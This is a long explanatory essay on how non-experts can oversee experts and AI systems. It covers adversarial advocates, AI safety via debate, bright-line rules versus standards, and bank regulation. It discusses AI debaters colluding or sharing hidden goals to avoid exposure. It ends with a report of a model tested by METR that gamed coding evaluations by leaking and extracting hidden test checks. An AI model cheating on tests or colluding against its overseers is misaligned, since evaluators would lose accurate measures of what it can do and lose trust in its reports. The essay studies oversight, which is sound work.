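A regulator who can't judge a developer's safety documents could give them to a rival developer and pay it for every mistake it finds. She would then only have to check whether each alleged mistake is real, as a layperson can confirm a security hole that someone else points out. English and American courts work in a similar way. The judge doesn't investigate and may know less about the facts than either side's lawyer, but each lawyer has a reason to mention what the other left out.

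### Opposed interests in place of knowledge

The used-car buyers who assumed the worst about silent sellers didn't need sellers to compete, but they had to know that a seller held a certificate and work out what his silence meant. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when competition could spare a decision maker that effort. In their model, the parties can withhold facts but can't fake them. A decision maker who reasons well, and knows which facts matter and what each party wants, may not need competition. If she lacks that knowledge, adding parties doesn't generally help, but it can if their interests are opposed enough.

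Suppose a fire destroys a shop's stock and an arbitrator has to set the compensation. The shopkeeper and the insurer both know the loss was £60,000, but the arbitrator simply believes whatever the papers in front of her suggest. If the shopkeeper's receipts suggest £80,000, the insurer gains by producing the record of a large sale the week before. If that brings the figure down to £45,000, the shopkeeper gains by producing a late delivery note. At any figure other than £60,000, one of them has a reason to produce another paper, so the process stops only at the true figure, and the arbitrator doesn't have to guess what either side is hiding.

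Competition between advocates helps much less when they want the same thing. A householder who called in two furnace salesmen would learn about the tricks in each one's charts, but neither would tell her to spend the money on insulation instead, because both want to sell her a furnace.

The arbitrator also relies on both sides knowing everything relevant, and on documents that nobody can forge and that cost nothing to produce. Vaccari (2023) studied two well-informed, opposed parties who can misreport at a reasonable cost. Under plausible assumptions about how the decision maker interprets their reports, she learns only part of what they know. When evidence is costly to present, a party who expects the other side's documents to correct the arbitrator anyway has less reason to present its own, so adding a second party can make the first disclose less.

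### Why two partisans may find more than one neutral

The shopkeeper and the insurer already had the facts, but often somebody has to look for them. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why hiring two people who each want a particular outcome can be cheaper than hiring one person who doesn't care about the outcome.

Suppose a council may raise a speed limit, lower it or leave it alone. There may be evidence for raising it and, separately, evidence for lowering it. Searching for either kind takes £1,000 worth of somebody's time and has a 40 per cent chance of success. The council can't see how hard anyone looked, so it can base pay only on its decision. If it receives evidence on both sides, or on neither, it leaves the limit alone.

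A neutral investigator who finds evidence on both sides therefore gets the same result as one who never searched. The council has to pay her a bonus when the limit changes. She earns it 40 per cent of the time if she looks for one kind of evidence, and 48 per cent of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6) if she looks for both, since exactly one search must then succeed. The second search costs her £1,000 and adds 8 percentage points, so the bonus has to be £1,000 / 0.08 = £12,500 to make it worthwhile. She then expects £6,000 for work that costs her £2,000.

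An advocate who gets a bonus only if the limit goes up earns it when he finds his evidence and his opponent finds none, which happens 24 per cent of the time. A bonus of about £4,170 is enough to make him look, because it gives him an expected £1,000, which just covers his costs. Two opposed advocates therefore do the same work for an expected £2,000. The neutral investigator's incentive to make the second search weakens as evidence becomes easier to find. If each search succeeds more than half the time, the second search lowers her chance of a bonus, so no bonus will persuade her to make it.

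This advantage relies heavily on the rule that pay depends on the decision. If the council could pay £2,500 for each genuine piece of evidence, the neutral investigator would also cost £2,000. *Partisan Advocates* allows pay to depend on the information provided, and still finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents. Both kinds of searcher also have reasons to hide evidence. A neutral investigator who found evidence on both sides could hide half of it and collect £12,500. An advocate who happens to find evidence for the other side will hide it too, and the council then learns of it only if his opponent finds it.

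OpenAI's rule that a team member must write a dissent before each large training run looks weak on this reasoning, because the dissenter would probably search harder for problems if he gained something when his objection stopped the run.

### A novice and two experts

The arbitrator could read a receipt, but the problem is harder when the listener can't assess the evidence either. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) imagines a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and has no opinion of her own that she trusts. He calls a statement exoteric if the novice can tell whether it is true, and esoteric if it belongs to the experts' field and she can't. Most of an expert's argument is esoteric, and so is the link between the evidence and the conclusion. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might still help her choose.

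| Evidence | What the novice can look at | What can spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Whether each side answers the other's points | Polish and coaching |
| Agreement from other experts | How many take each side | Followers who copy one leader |
| Appraisals by people who assess experts | Degrees, accreditation, work experience | Assessors who share the expert's mistakes |
| Interests and biases | Who pays each expert, and for what | Hidden interests, or the same one on both sides |
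| Track record | Earlier claims that anyone can now check | An expert who is reliable until it matters |

A novice needs to follow an expert's argument only if she wants to use it directly, by accepting its premises and seeing that they support the conclusion. Goldman thinks she can also use it indirectly. If one expert answers every objection while the other repeatedly leaves objections unanswered, the first expert's superior knowledge is a reasonable explanation, even though the novice can't judge the answers herself. Goldman treats this pattern as a fallible sign of expertise, and he trusts speed and fluency even less, because a well-coached witness has both.

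Track records work because some claims that only experts can check at first can later be checked by anyone. A layman can't check an astronomer's calculations, but he can see whether the predicted eclipse happens. The value of agreement among experts depends on whether they judge independently. Suppose each expert gets yes-or-no questions right 70 per cent of the time. If three of them judge independently and agree, they are right about 93 per cent of the time. If two of the three always repeat what the third says, the figure stays at 70 per cent.

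Goldman claims only that a novice can sometimes choose well. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic that trying to pick a side will leave the novice with a better justified judgement. Goldman's list also fits human experts better than a very capable machine. Agreement and credentials require other people who understand the subject about as well as the experts do. If nobody does, the novice is left mainly with track records, visible interests and the way each side handles the other's objections.

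### Debate between AI systems

In 2018 three researchers then at OpenAI proposed training AI systems on this last kind of evidence. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described a game with simple rules:

1. A person asks a question, and two AI systems, Alice and Bob, each commit to an answer. They may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
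3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who made the most useful true statements.
4. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, and training pushes both systems towards whatever wins.

Suppose a judge asks two debaters where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which the judge prefers because it's warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express passport service takes only two weeks. The debate stops when neither side expects another statement to change the judge's mind. If Alice drops Alaska and starts arguing for Hawaii, she loses, because she has conceded that Bali is better than Alaska.

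A debate follows a single path through the tree of possible arguments, in which each statement branches into every possible reply, so nobody lists all the reasons for and against each place. If each statement has two possible replies and a debate lasts 20 steps, the tree has 1,048,576 end points, but the judge reads only 20 statements. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where an amateur can't judge a professional's move but can watch two professionals play on from it and count the score at the end.

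Counting prime numbers shows why one path can be enough. Suppose Alice claims that there are 82,026 primes below 1,048,576, when there are 82,025. The judge can test whether one number is prime but has no time to test a million. Alice has to split her total between the lower and upper halves of the range. The true figures are 43,390 and 38,635, so at least one of hers must be wrong. Say she claims 38,636 for the upper half. Bob points to it, and Alice has to split that total in the same way. After 20 splits she is defending a false claim about a single number, which the judge tests. The judge has done 20 additions and one test. If Alice had given the right total, Bob would have had no false half to point to.

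Irving and colleagues prove a general version. A judge working alone can settle the questions in P, and with one adviser she can check the answers to questions in NP. With two opposed debaters and enough rounds, a fast judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the same class that interactive proofs reach. The theorem assumes that each debater always makes the best possible statement, however much computing that takes, and that the judge applies her rule without error. For real debaters and human judges, the proposal depends on the empirical claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

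Irving and colleagues tested this on pictures of handwritten digits. Their judge was a small neural network that had learned to recognise digits from a few visible pixels. With six random pixels, it was right 59.4 per cent of the time. In the debates, two programs saw the whole picture, each named a digit, and they took turns revealing pixels, three each. One program was honest and the other lied. Neither could change a pixel, but they could pick misleading ones. The judge sided with the honest program on 88.9 per cent of the pictures. With four pixels in total, debate raised accuracy from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent.

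The rule that debaters commit to their answers mattered a lot. Without it, the liar could win with any wrong digit the judge settled on, and accuracy was 74.4 per cent with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four. The experiment tested a judge who saw less than the debaters, not one who reasoned less well, and the debaters couldn't forge pixels. In this respect it was close to the arbitrator's case.

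### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob beat Alice's false count of primes because he could tell which half was wrong. In 2020, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes used the term "obfuscated arguments" for the problem that arises when a debater can't tell which part of an argument is wrong. Her team had run into it in their experiments without trying to create it.

Suppose Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, but it is the product of two large primes. Bob can quickly test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. Alice says that if the number weren't prime, it would have a factor of at most 300 digits. She splits that range in two and claims that neither half contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but to know which, he would have to find a factor, which is the hard problem that RSA signatures rely on. So he guesses,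 Alice splits the half he picked, and they repeat this for about 1,000 rounds, until a single number is left. That number almost certainly doesn't divide the original, so when the judge checks it, Alice wins.

This lie would fail in practice, because the judge could run the quick test herself. Few questions about software or public policy have such a test. Changing who wins when Bob can't point to the flaw doesn't solve the problem either. If Alice wins, she can defend falsehoods by hiding the flaw in a long argument, and if Bob wins just by insisting that there must be a flaw, he can defeat any argument too long for the judge to read.

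*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Irving and two colleagues, offers a partial answer. It describes debates in which the side with the correct answer can expect to do better even if its computing power is limited. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could judge, even though the judge reads only a little of it. A system that wrote a program would have to explain every part of it, which removes much of the original game's appeal.

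### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then picks one of his estimates and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. In the last round, a human judges the claim directly. Alice gains an amount that depends on how wrong Bob's estimate was, or loses that amount if she chose the wrong direction.

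Suppose Alice's argument has ten parts that must all be true, and she knows that one is false but not which. Bob says that exactly one is false, so the argument fails, and he gives each part a 90 per cent chance of being true. If Alice says that one of these figures is too low, she gains 10 points if the part is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 90 if it is false. On average she gains nothing, and she does no better by saying that the figure is too high. So she can't profit from a flaw that neither of them can locate. If all ten parts were true and Alice knew it, she would gain 10 points by saying that any one of the figures was too low.

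That gain is small, which is a problem for honest provers. Bob can reject a ten-step argument by doubting each step by only 10 points, and a 100-step argument by doubting each step by only 1 point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee an honest prover a way to win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probability of its parts can't change the conclusion much. Their example is the claim that most studies support a drug. If 60 of 90 studies do, Bob has to doubt each of the 60 by 25 points to deny that they are a majority, and if Alice knows the studies are sound, she can easily exploit such large errors. Long mathematical proofs generally aren't stable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and keep debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

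The guarantee against a dishonest prover doesn't need stability. When Alice has no stable argument for a true answer, the rules reject it, so the failure is in the safe direction. Other conditions limit both guarantees:

- An honest Alice must know the answer to every smaller claim that might come up.
- The guarantee against lies holds on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one.
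- Bob needs more computing than Alice, by a factor that includes 2 to the power of three times the number of parts. That is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to split claims into very few parts at a time.
- The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists. The method it uses to build him needs the true answers, so a developer would have to hope that training finds him.

The new rules make useful training signals more common. Suppose Alice splits each claim into four parts, ten levels deep. Under the old rules, Bob would have to pick parts of an obfuscated argument at random, and he would find a single flaw in about one debate in a million. If the argument is stable enough that the probability of a wrong conclusion is at most twice the error in each part, the new rules need on the order of 1,000 debates to produce a useful signal.

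The theorem warrants some caution because the first version contained an error in the definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed the error, and the corrected paper appeared in July 2026. According to the paper, the full safety case has many more gaps to fill, including systematic mistakes by the human who judges the last round.

### What happened when people and models judged

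Early experiments on language models were encouraging, though the judges' disadvantage was an easy one to overcome. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. The debaters could quote the story, and a program verified the quotations. After debates, human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time and weaker models acting as judges did so 76 per cent of the time, compared with 60 and 48 per cent without any help.

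*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, by Kenton and colleagues (also 2024), tested weaker models as judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and logic. Debate again helped when the debaters had read something that the judge hadn't. Results were mixed when the judge and debaters had the same information and the debaters' only advantage was better reasoning, which is closer to supervising a very capable AI system.

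These studies mostly compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer and is assigned the wrong one half the time. A judge who always trusts the adviser is therefore right only half the time, so almost any method looks good beside consultancy. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used a more realistic comparison, because real advisers are usually right and the people supervising them know it. Knowing this encourages automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct, and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes.

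In their first study, Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people online and gave them hard questions with two possible answers. Participants could talk to a version of GPT-4 that had answered 75 per cent of these questions correctly. Half of them first read its arguments for both answers. Everyone stated how likely they thought each answer was, before and after the conversation.

Reading both arguments made people more accurate on the questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, but gave no overall advantage. The share of questions the model gets wrong helps explain this. If a method adds 12 points of accuracy on the quarter of questions that the model gets wrong, it gains 3 points overall, but losing 4 points on the other three quarters cancels that gain. A supervisor who mainly fears rare, serious errors might accept this trade-off, but she would need to know about it.

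In the second study, participants checked GPT-4's longer answers by searching online, and half of them also got advice from GPT-4 on how to do the research. Both groups became more confident in the answers after searching, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both people and models working alone. On factual questions, people who kept talking to the model after its first reply did worse. People working with the model had probably done better because they answered the questions they already knew and otherwise deferred to the model. This advantage shrinks as models become able to answer whatever their supervisors can.

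Neither study tested a full debate, because the two sides never answered each other. Hearing both sides without rebuttal can still be hard to improve on. Recchia and colleagues note that Arnesen and colleagues (2024), who trained models to debate, found this format the strongest of the alternatives they compared with debate.

Rahman and colleagues did use rebuttals, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). People with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged disputed factual claims with help from two opposed AI advisers or from one. Debate improved accuracy by 10 per cent overall compared with a single adviser, but the gain was about 15 per cent for people with mainstream views and only about 5 per cent for sceptics. Irving and colleagues had worried about this, since a judge who already believes a false claim may not listen to the side that denies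 it. AI judges told to imitate people with particular beliefs were right 78.5 per cent of the time, against 70.1 per cent for human judges. Replacing human judges with models might therefore raise accuracy, but someone would then have to supervise the models.

### Questions that favour the liar

Even with equal debaters and an unbiased judge, one side of a question can be easier to argue. A debater can win by refuting one point, which keeps debates short. But if a true conclusion rests on 30 pieces of weak evidence, a dishonest opponent can attack the weakest and ignore the rest. Irving and colleagues reply that the debaters should state how confident they are in each point, so that a weak point is vulnerable only if someone has overstated it. This is sensible, but it adds more probabilities to the debate, and people find probabilities hard to judge.

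Chance events are more difficult. Suppose Alice defends a cheap flood wall by describing one possible future in which every winter is dry. Each winter has an even chance of being dry, so Bob can't call any single step implausible, but the probability of 20 dry winters in a row is about one in a million. Bob can describe another future, just as plausible at each step, in which the town floods. But a dishonest Bob could use the same trick against a fair forecast. Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

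One proposed general safeguard is to let debaters argue that a question can't be settled in the steps available. The other side then has to try to settle it, and the judge sees whether it succeeds. This reduces confident wrong answers but leaves some questions unanswered. If debaters could always win with this argument, the method would be useless, but the supervisor would at least see that happening.

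### When the advocates agree

An adversary protects the judge only from mistakes that the adversary notices. Two systems trained on similar data may make the same mistake, and then neither will challenge it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) provides some evidence for this. It measured how often language models make the same mistakes, adjusting for chance agreement, and found that the overlap grows as models become more capable. It also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them.

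The best reply is that debate is only meant to draw out knowledge that at least one side has. If both debaters sincerely believe something false, the judge still learns their real opinion, and they haven't deceived her. That is a fair reply when she wants honest advice. It's much less reassuring when she relies on the second system to find security holes in the first one's code, because an attacker needs only one hole that both missed.

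Debaters might both know the truth and agree to hide it. To prevent this, Irving and colleagues insist that one side's gain must be the other's loss. Colluding then brings no joint gain, and a debater who lets a lie pass gives up a win. They do not reward both debaters for being honest because, they point out, nobody can define honesty well enough to reward it, and two systems could tell consistent lies and both be rewarded.

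The players may still share interests outside the game. Two barristers paid by the day both gain from a longer trial, even though only one can win it. Two AI systems might both prefer looser monitoring, and care more about that than about winning a debate. The supervisor can make silence less attractive by raising the reward for exposing a lie. She can also test for collusion by telling one debater to lie and seeing whether the other reports it, much as the agency in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings. However, a reward affects only a system that cares about it, and a colluding pair that recognised the planted lie would report it and keep quiet about their own.

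The risk of collusion depends partly on who the debaters are. Irving and colleagues want them to be equally strong, because a much stronger liar could make claims that its opponent can't refute. The easy way to arrange that is to have a system debate a copy of itself. They even suggest letting each copy see the other's internal activity, which would make a deliberate lie easy to notice, though not necessarily easy to refute. But if a system hides a goal from its supervisors, its copy has the same goal, and the two can predict each other's actions without communicating. A system from a different developer is less likely to share the goal, but it may be weaker. The best models from two rival companies would come close to meeting both requirements, as long as neither company gets far ahead.

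## Bright-line rules

A judge who has heard two advocates still has to decide which was right. She can avoid this by settling in advance which facts will count and ignoring the rest. A bright-line rule depends on a few plain facts, so anyone can see whether it has been broken without using judgement. A standard, such as a duty to take reasonable care, sets an aim, and a court has to work out afterwards what it required.

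Montana has tried both a vague standard and a fixed speed limit on the same roads. From December 1995, its drivers had no numerical limit by day and only had to go at a "reasonable and prudent" speed. The following March, a patrolman stopped Rudy Stanko for doing 85 miles an hour. Stanko told the court that his car was nearly new and that he had never had an accident, and the patrolman never said what speed would have been acceptable. In 1998 the state's Supreme Court struck the law down as too vague, and the next year the legislature set a limit of 75 on the interstate highways. An officer can enforce that limit with a radar gun, and a racing driver who could safely do 100 gets the same ticket as everyone else.

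### Thinking first or thinking later

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. He treated complexity as a separate question, since a rule can run to hundreds of pages and a standard can be two words long.

A rule costs more to write than a standard but less to apply. Suppose it takes £1 million of research to find a safe limit for a chemical in river water, and £100 to test a sample against it. Without a limit, a court needs £5,000 of expert evidence each time it decides whether a factory's discharge was reasonable. The limit is cheaper overall from the 205th case on. Factories also save money, because they can look up the limit instead of paying a lawyer to predict what a court would decide. But a rule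 for a question that comes up only twice in a century would cost more than it saved.

Standards also give the better-informed side more chances to exploit what it knows. Whether a precaution was reasonable depends on what it would have cost, and often only the actor knows that. If a £20,000 filter would have prevented £50,000 of damage, the factory should have fitted it. But if the factory persuades the court that the filter costs £60,000, it avoids liability for leaving it out. Under a fixed discharge limit, the factory has no reason to lie about the filter's cost, because the cost doesn't affect whether it broke the limit.

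The same applies to arguments in general. Suppose a guard has to stop people taking disk drives out of a laboratory unless they have a good reason. If a thief has a 5 per cent chance of talking his way past the guard on each attempt, he has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. A much more persuasive thief might need only one attempt. If no drive may leave for any reason, the guard has nothing to weigh, and a brilliant excuse works no better than a poor one. A guard who knows that he can't tell brilliant excuses from true ones is better off with such a rule. But the rule would do serious harm if the building caught fire and the only copy of the laboratory's research was on one of the drives.

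The guard still needs the nerve to refuse, and the thief can go to the director, who has the power to change the rule. Somebody also had to think of including drives in the rule. A rule lets the checker do the hard thinking in advance, with years to consult experts and without the actor present. Regulators rarely manage to exclude the actor, because the firms they regulate know the most about the subject. Before 2008, banking regulators gave banks a large role in setting the rules.

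### The dog and the frisbee

In *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), Andrew Haldane, then in charge of financial stability at the Bank of England, and Vasileios Madouros, an economist there, argued that bank regulators should rely on simple rules, as a dog does when it catches a frisbee. Calculating where a frisbee will land is a hard physics problem, but a dog can catch one by running so that the angle of its gaze stays roughly constant.

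They compared two measures of a bank's capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The leverage ratio is capital divided by total assets. The risk-weighted ratio divides the same capital by assets weighted according to how risky regulators judge them. Suppose a bank has £4 billion of capital and £100 billion of assets, half in government bonds weighted at zero and half in business loans weighted at 100 per cent. Its leverage ratio is 4 per cent and its risk-weighted ratio is 8 per cent. If it swaps £25 billion of the loans for highly rated securities weighted at 20 per cent, its weighted assets fall from £50 billion to £30 billion. Its risk-weighted ratio rises to 13 per cent, while its leverage ratio stays at 4 per cent. The swap makes the bank safer only if the securities deserve their rating, but it raises the risk-weighted ratio either way.

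The first international agreement on bank capital, Basel I, was 30 pages long in 1988, and a banker could do the sums with pen and paper. From 1996 banks could use their own models for some of the estimates, so the rule was no longer a bright line, because the banks it constrained were doing much of the measuring. By 2010 the third version had 616 pages, and Haldane and Madouros reckoned that a large bank might have to estimate several million figures to comply.

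Their case for simplicity was partly statistical. A model with many adjustable parts will fit past data closely, including accidents that won't recur, and so may predict badly. *Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with curves of varying complexity fitted to 30 noisy readings of London's temperature over a year. A curve too simple to be right predicted the whole year better than a very flexible one, which also fitted chance variation. Models of bank crises run the same risk, because crises are rare and data on them are always scarce.

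Haldane and Madouros's main test covered about 100 banks that had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. Of these, 37 later failed or needed government help. These 37 banks had leverage ratios that were on average 1.2 percentage points lower than those of the other banks, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The risk-weighted ratios of the two groups did not differ significantly.

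Aikman and colleagues extended this to 116 banks, of which 42 failed. The cutoff that best separated the groups was a leverage ratio of 4.15 per cent. It caught 74 per cent of the banks that failed, but also flagged 35 per cent of those that survived. The gap between those rates is about 40 points, compared with 22 for the best cutoff on the risk-weighted ratio. The leverage cutoff flagged about 31 banks that failed and 26 that survived, so a flagged bank was only slightly more likely to fail than not. They also chose each cutoff using the same banks they tested it on, which overstates the accuracy of both measures.

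The plain leverage ratio gave warning of trouble at the Swiss bank UBS but not at the American bank Wachovia. UBS looked healthy on some other measures, but its leverage ratio was 1.7 per cent, and it needed rescuing. Wachovia's ratio was 5.6 per cent, well above the cutoff, yet it got into serious trouble, largely because it held risky mortgages.

### What happened to the ratio once it mattered

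This is weaker evidence against complexity than it seems. As Aikman and colleagues point out, banks still reported their 2006 ratios under Basel I, so the measure that did worse was fairly simple. The comparison did not include the elaborate models that Haldane and Madouros disliked. Simpler methods did beat some complex models elsewhere. With data on only 100 banks, a formula with five indicators predicted failures worse than assuming that every bank had the same average risk.

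The result also reversed in the United States. Haldane and Madouros looked at about 8,500 American banks, most of them small, of which 442 failed. In this sample, the risk-weighted ratio was a significant predictor of failure and the leverage ratio was not. One possible reason is that small banks are simpler, so regulators can set sensible risk weights for them. Another is that American regulators already enforced a minimum leverage ratio, which may have encouraged banks to meet it and then buy riskier assets.

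Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021), on a Bank of England staff blog, found the same reversal among 76 large banks. The leverage ratio was the best single predictor overall, and the risk-weighted ratio, which regulators everywhere had been enforcing, was the worst. In North America, where regulators had enforced both, the risk-weighted ratio did better. This fits Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. Buckmann and colleagues add that the risks may simply have differed between regions. *Predicting bank failures* (Yang, 2016) examined 417 failures and also found that the better ratio varied with the kind of bank.

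Smith (2020), in *The leverage ratio*, also from the Bank of England's blog, concluded that banks did not seem to have taken more risks after regulators adopted a leverage ratio requirement. The fear that they would may have been exaggerated.

Buckmann and colleagues proposed using several simple rules at once. For catching more than 80 per cent of failures, a combination of the leverage ratio, the risk-weighted ratio and a measure of stable funding gave fewer false alarms than any one of them. Each minimum could also be lower. Catching 85 per cent of failures required a minimum leverage ratio of 5 per cent on its own, but only 4.15 per cent in combination. A bank would have to get round all three measures, which is harder than getting round one, though it could still try to game each of them.

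Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, although its leverage ratio had looked excellent, at 7.96 per cent at the end of 2022 (Gerlach and Curti 2024). The bank sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion, and depositors withdrew $40 billion the day after it announced the sale. The Mercatus Center, an American research centre that favours free markets, blames risk weights, which treated the bank's government bonds as safe although rising interest rates had cut their value. But the leverage ratio, which does not use risk weights, did not reveal the problem either.

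In *Economic Capital* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025), Hirtle and Plosser of the New York Federal Reserve used a more complex measure, estimating what each bank would be worth if its uninsured depositors fled. On that measure, Silicon Valley Bank was insolvent by the middle of 2022, while its accounting ratios stayed within the normal range. The measure also outperformed accounting ratios across 465 failures since 1997. So a more complex measure sometimes works better, but these banks had no reason to make themselves look good on one that nobody was using.

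An actor can also change the figure without changing the risk. At the end of May 2008, less than four months before it went bankrupt, the investment bank Lehman Brothers reported that its assets, on a measure investors followed, were 12.1 times its capital. The true figure was 13.9. Lehman had borrowed cash for a few days against about $50 billion of securities, handing over $105 of securities for every $100 of cash. The accounting rules let it record loans on those terms as sales, which took the securities off its books until the quarter was over.

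### Bonuses in gold

Lehman had obeyed a rule, or at least claimed to have, in a way that defeated its purpose. Tax advisers have long done the same. In the 1980s and 1990s, British employers owed National Insurance, a payroll tax, on cash wages but not on most payments in kind. The rate was roughly 10 per cent, so a £100,000 cash bonus incurred about £10,000 in tax. Some firms therefore paid bonuses in gold bars, which staff could sell for cash at once. When the government made gold taxable, advisers switched to other goods, such as diamonds and fine wine.

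Each new rule was easy to enforce but came too late for the scheme that had prompted it. In December 2004 a minister warned that the government would close any further schemes for disguising pay with effect from that day, however long the legislation took. Employers could no longer count on keeping the savings they made before Parliament passed a law.

Parliament went further in 2013 with a general anti-abuse rule, which has also covered National Insurance since 2014. Despite its name, it is a standard. The tax authority can cancel the benefit of an arrangement that is "abusive", meaning that nobody could reasonably regard it as a reasonable course of action, given the purpose of the tax law. The authority has to prove this, and must first ask a panel of outside experts for its opinion. The panel's first opinion, in 2017, concerned a company that had rewarded people in gold. The scheme was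 more elaborate than the old ones, but the panel found it unreasonable.

That outcome depended on judgement. Officials had to notice the scheme and understand its steps, and the panel had to decide what Parliament had wanted and whether a sensible adviser could have thought the scheme acceptable. Both succeeded because they were tax professionals, about as able as the scheme's designers. The double use of "reasonable" protects honest taxpayers, since an arrangement survives if some sensible people would defend it. It would also protect a very persuasive actor, who would only have to make a scheme look arguable.

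The vagueness has some value, because an adviser can't tell his client exactly how far he may go. Some rules need less help from a standard than others, because a kilogram of plutonium or a warehouse full of chips is much harder to relabel than a wage or a loan.

### What the list leaves out

A list of forbidden acts draws bright lines, but it protects only against the acts on it. Suppose there are 100 ways to cause some harm, and careful drafters have an independent 1 per cent chance of leaving out each one. The chance that they leave out at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. If the actor can see 1,000 ways, it is 99.996 per cent. To bring that down to 1 per cent, the drafters would have to miss each one only about once in 100,000 times.

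The calculation assumes that omissions are independent. Drafters tend to overlook whole families of acts together, which makes a complete list somewhat more likely but means that an incomplete list will have many gaps. A more serious problem is that drafters can't list acts they can't imagine. If 900 of the 1,000 ways are as unfamiliar to them as the one-winter sealant was to the householder, careful drafting won't get those 900 onto the list.

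The drafters can add each new act to the list after somebody has used it, which is tolerable for bonuses paid in wine. But if there are 1,000 ways to cause a harm and the list omits 10, society may suffer the harm up to ten times before the list is complete, and some harms are too serious to allow even once.

The alternative is to list what the actor may do and forbid everything else. Britain did this with recreational drugs. It had banned substances one by one, but chemists kept making slightly altered versions that were still legal. European officials recorded 101 new drugs in 2014. Since 2016 it has been illegal to supply anything that affects the mind, apart from exceptions such as alcohol, caffeine and medicines, so lawmakers don't have to anticipate each new molecule. Lawyers then turned to the exceptions. In 2017 trials of people selling laughing gas collapsed because the gas is also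 a medicine, but the Court of Appeal ruled against the sellers on this point later that year.

Leaving an item off a list of permitted acts causes inconvenience instead of harm, and whoever is inconvenienced will complain. The remaining danger is that the drafters permit something harmful by mistake. If they permit 50 acts and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one mistake is about 40 per cent. That risk is high, but it doesn't grow when the actor gets better at thinking of things to do.

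It does grow if harmless acts can add up to a harmful one. An assistant allowed to read customers' records and send email can leak the records. Fifty permitted acts make 1,225 pairs and more than 300 million sequences of five, which is more than any drafter will check. A cleverer actor would find more of the harmful ones. The drafters can shorten the list, but a shorter list soon blocks many useful jobs. If the list covers 95 per cent of the steps that useful jobs require, a 20-step job has only a 36 per cent chance of staying within it. The actor will ask for additions, often with good reason, and the checker will again have to judge its arguments.

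### Scoring a model that cheats

Tests of AI systems mostly rely on bright lines too. For example, a tester gives a model a programming task and runs hidden checks on the result. If the checks pass, the model has succeeded, and the tester doesn't have to judge how it did the work.

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran into the limits of this in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the hidden checks. In another it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR acknowledged that the wording of its instructions may partly explain the rate.

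METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. Suppose a model solves three of ten long tasks honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 80 per cent if it counts as success, and 60 per cent if the tester excludes those five tasks. METR's estimates also varied with how it counted cheating.

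| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR did not regard any of these figures as robust. Its usual method resembles the anti-abuse rule. METR defines cheating to include exploiting bugs in the test and using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. Someone has to notice the trick and then decide what those limits were. A trick that METR missed would count as an honest success and raise the 11.3-hour figure. The figure could also be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it properly.

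METR then fell back on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-run trend in AI progress. From these it judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. This is a sensible judgement, but some of the evidence for it came from the model's developer, which also had the legal right to stop METR publishing conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says that OpenAI's review led to no change in METR's conclusions, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

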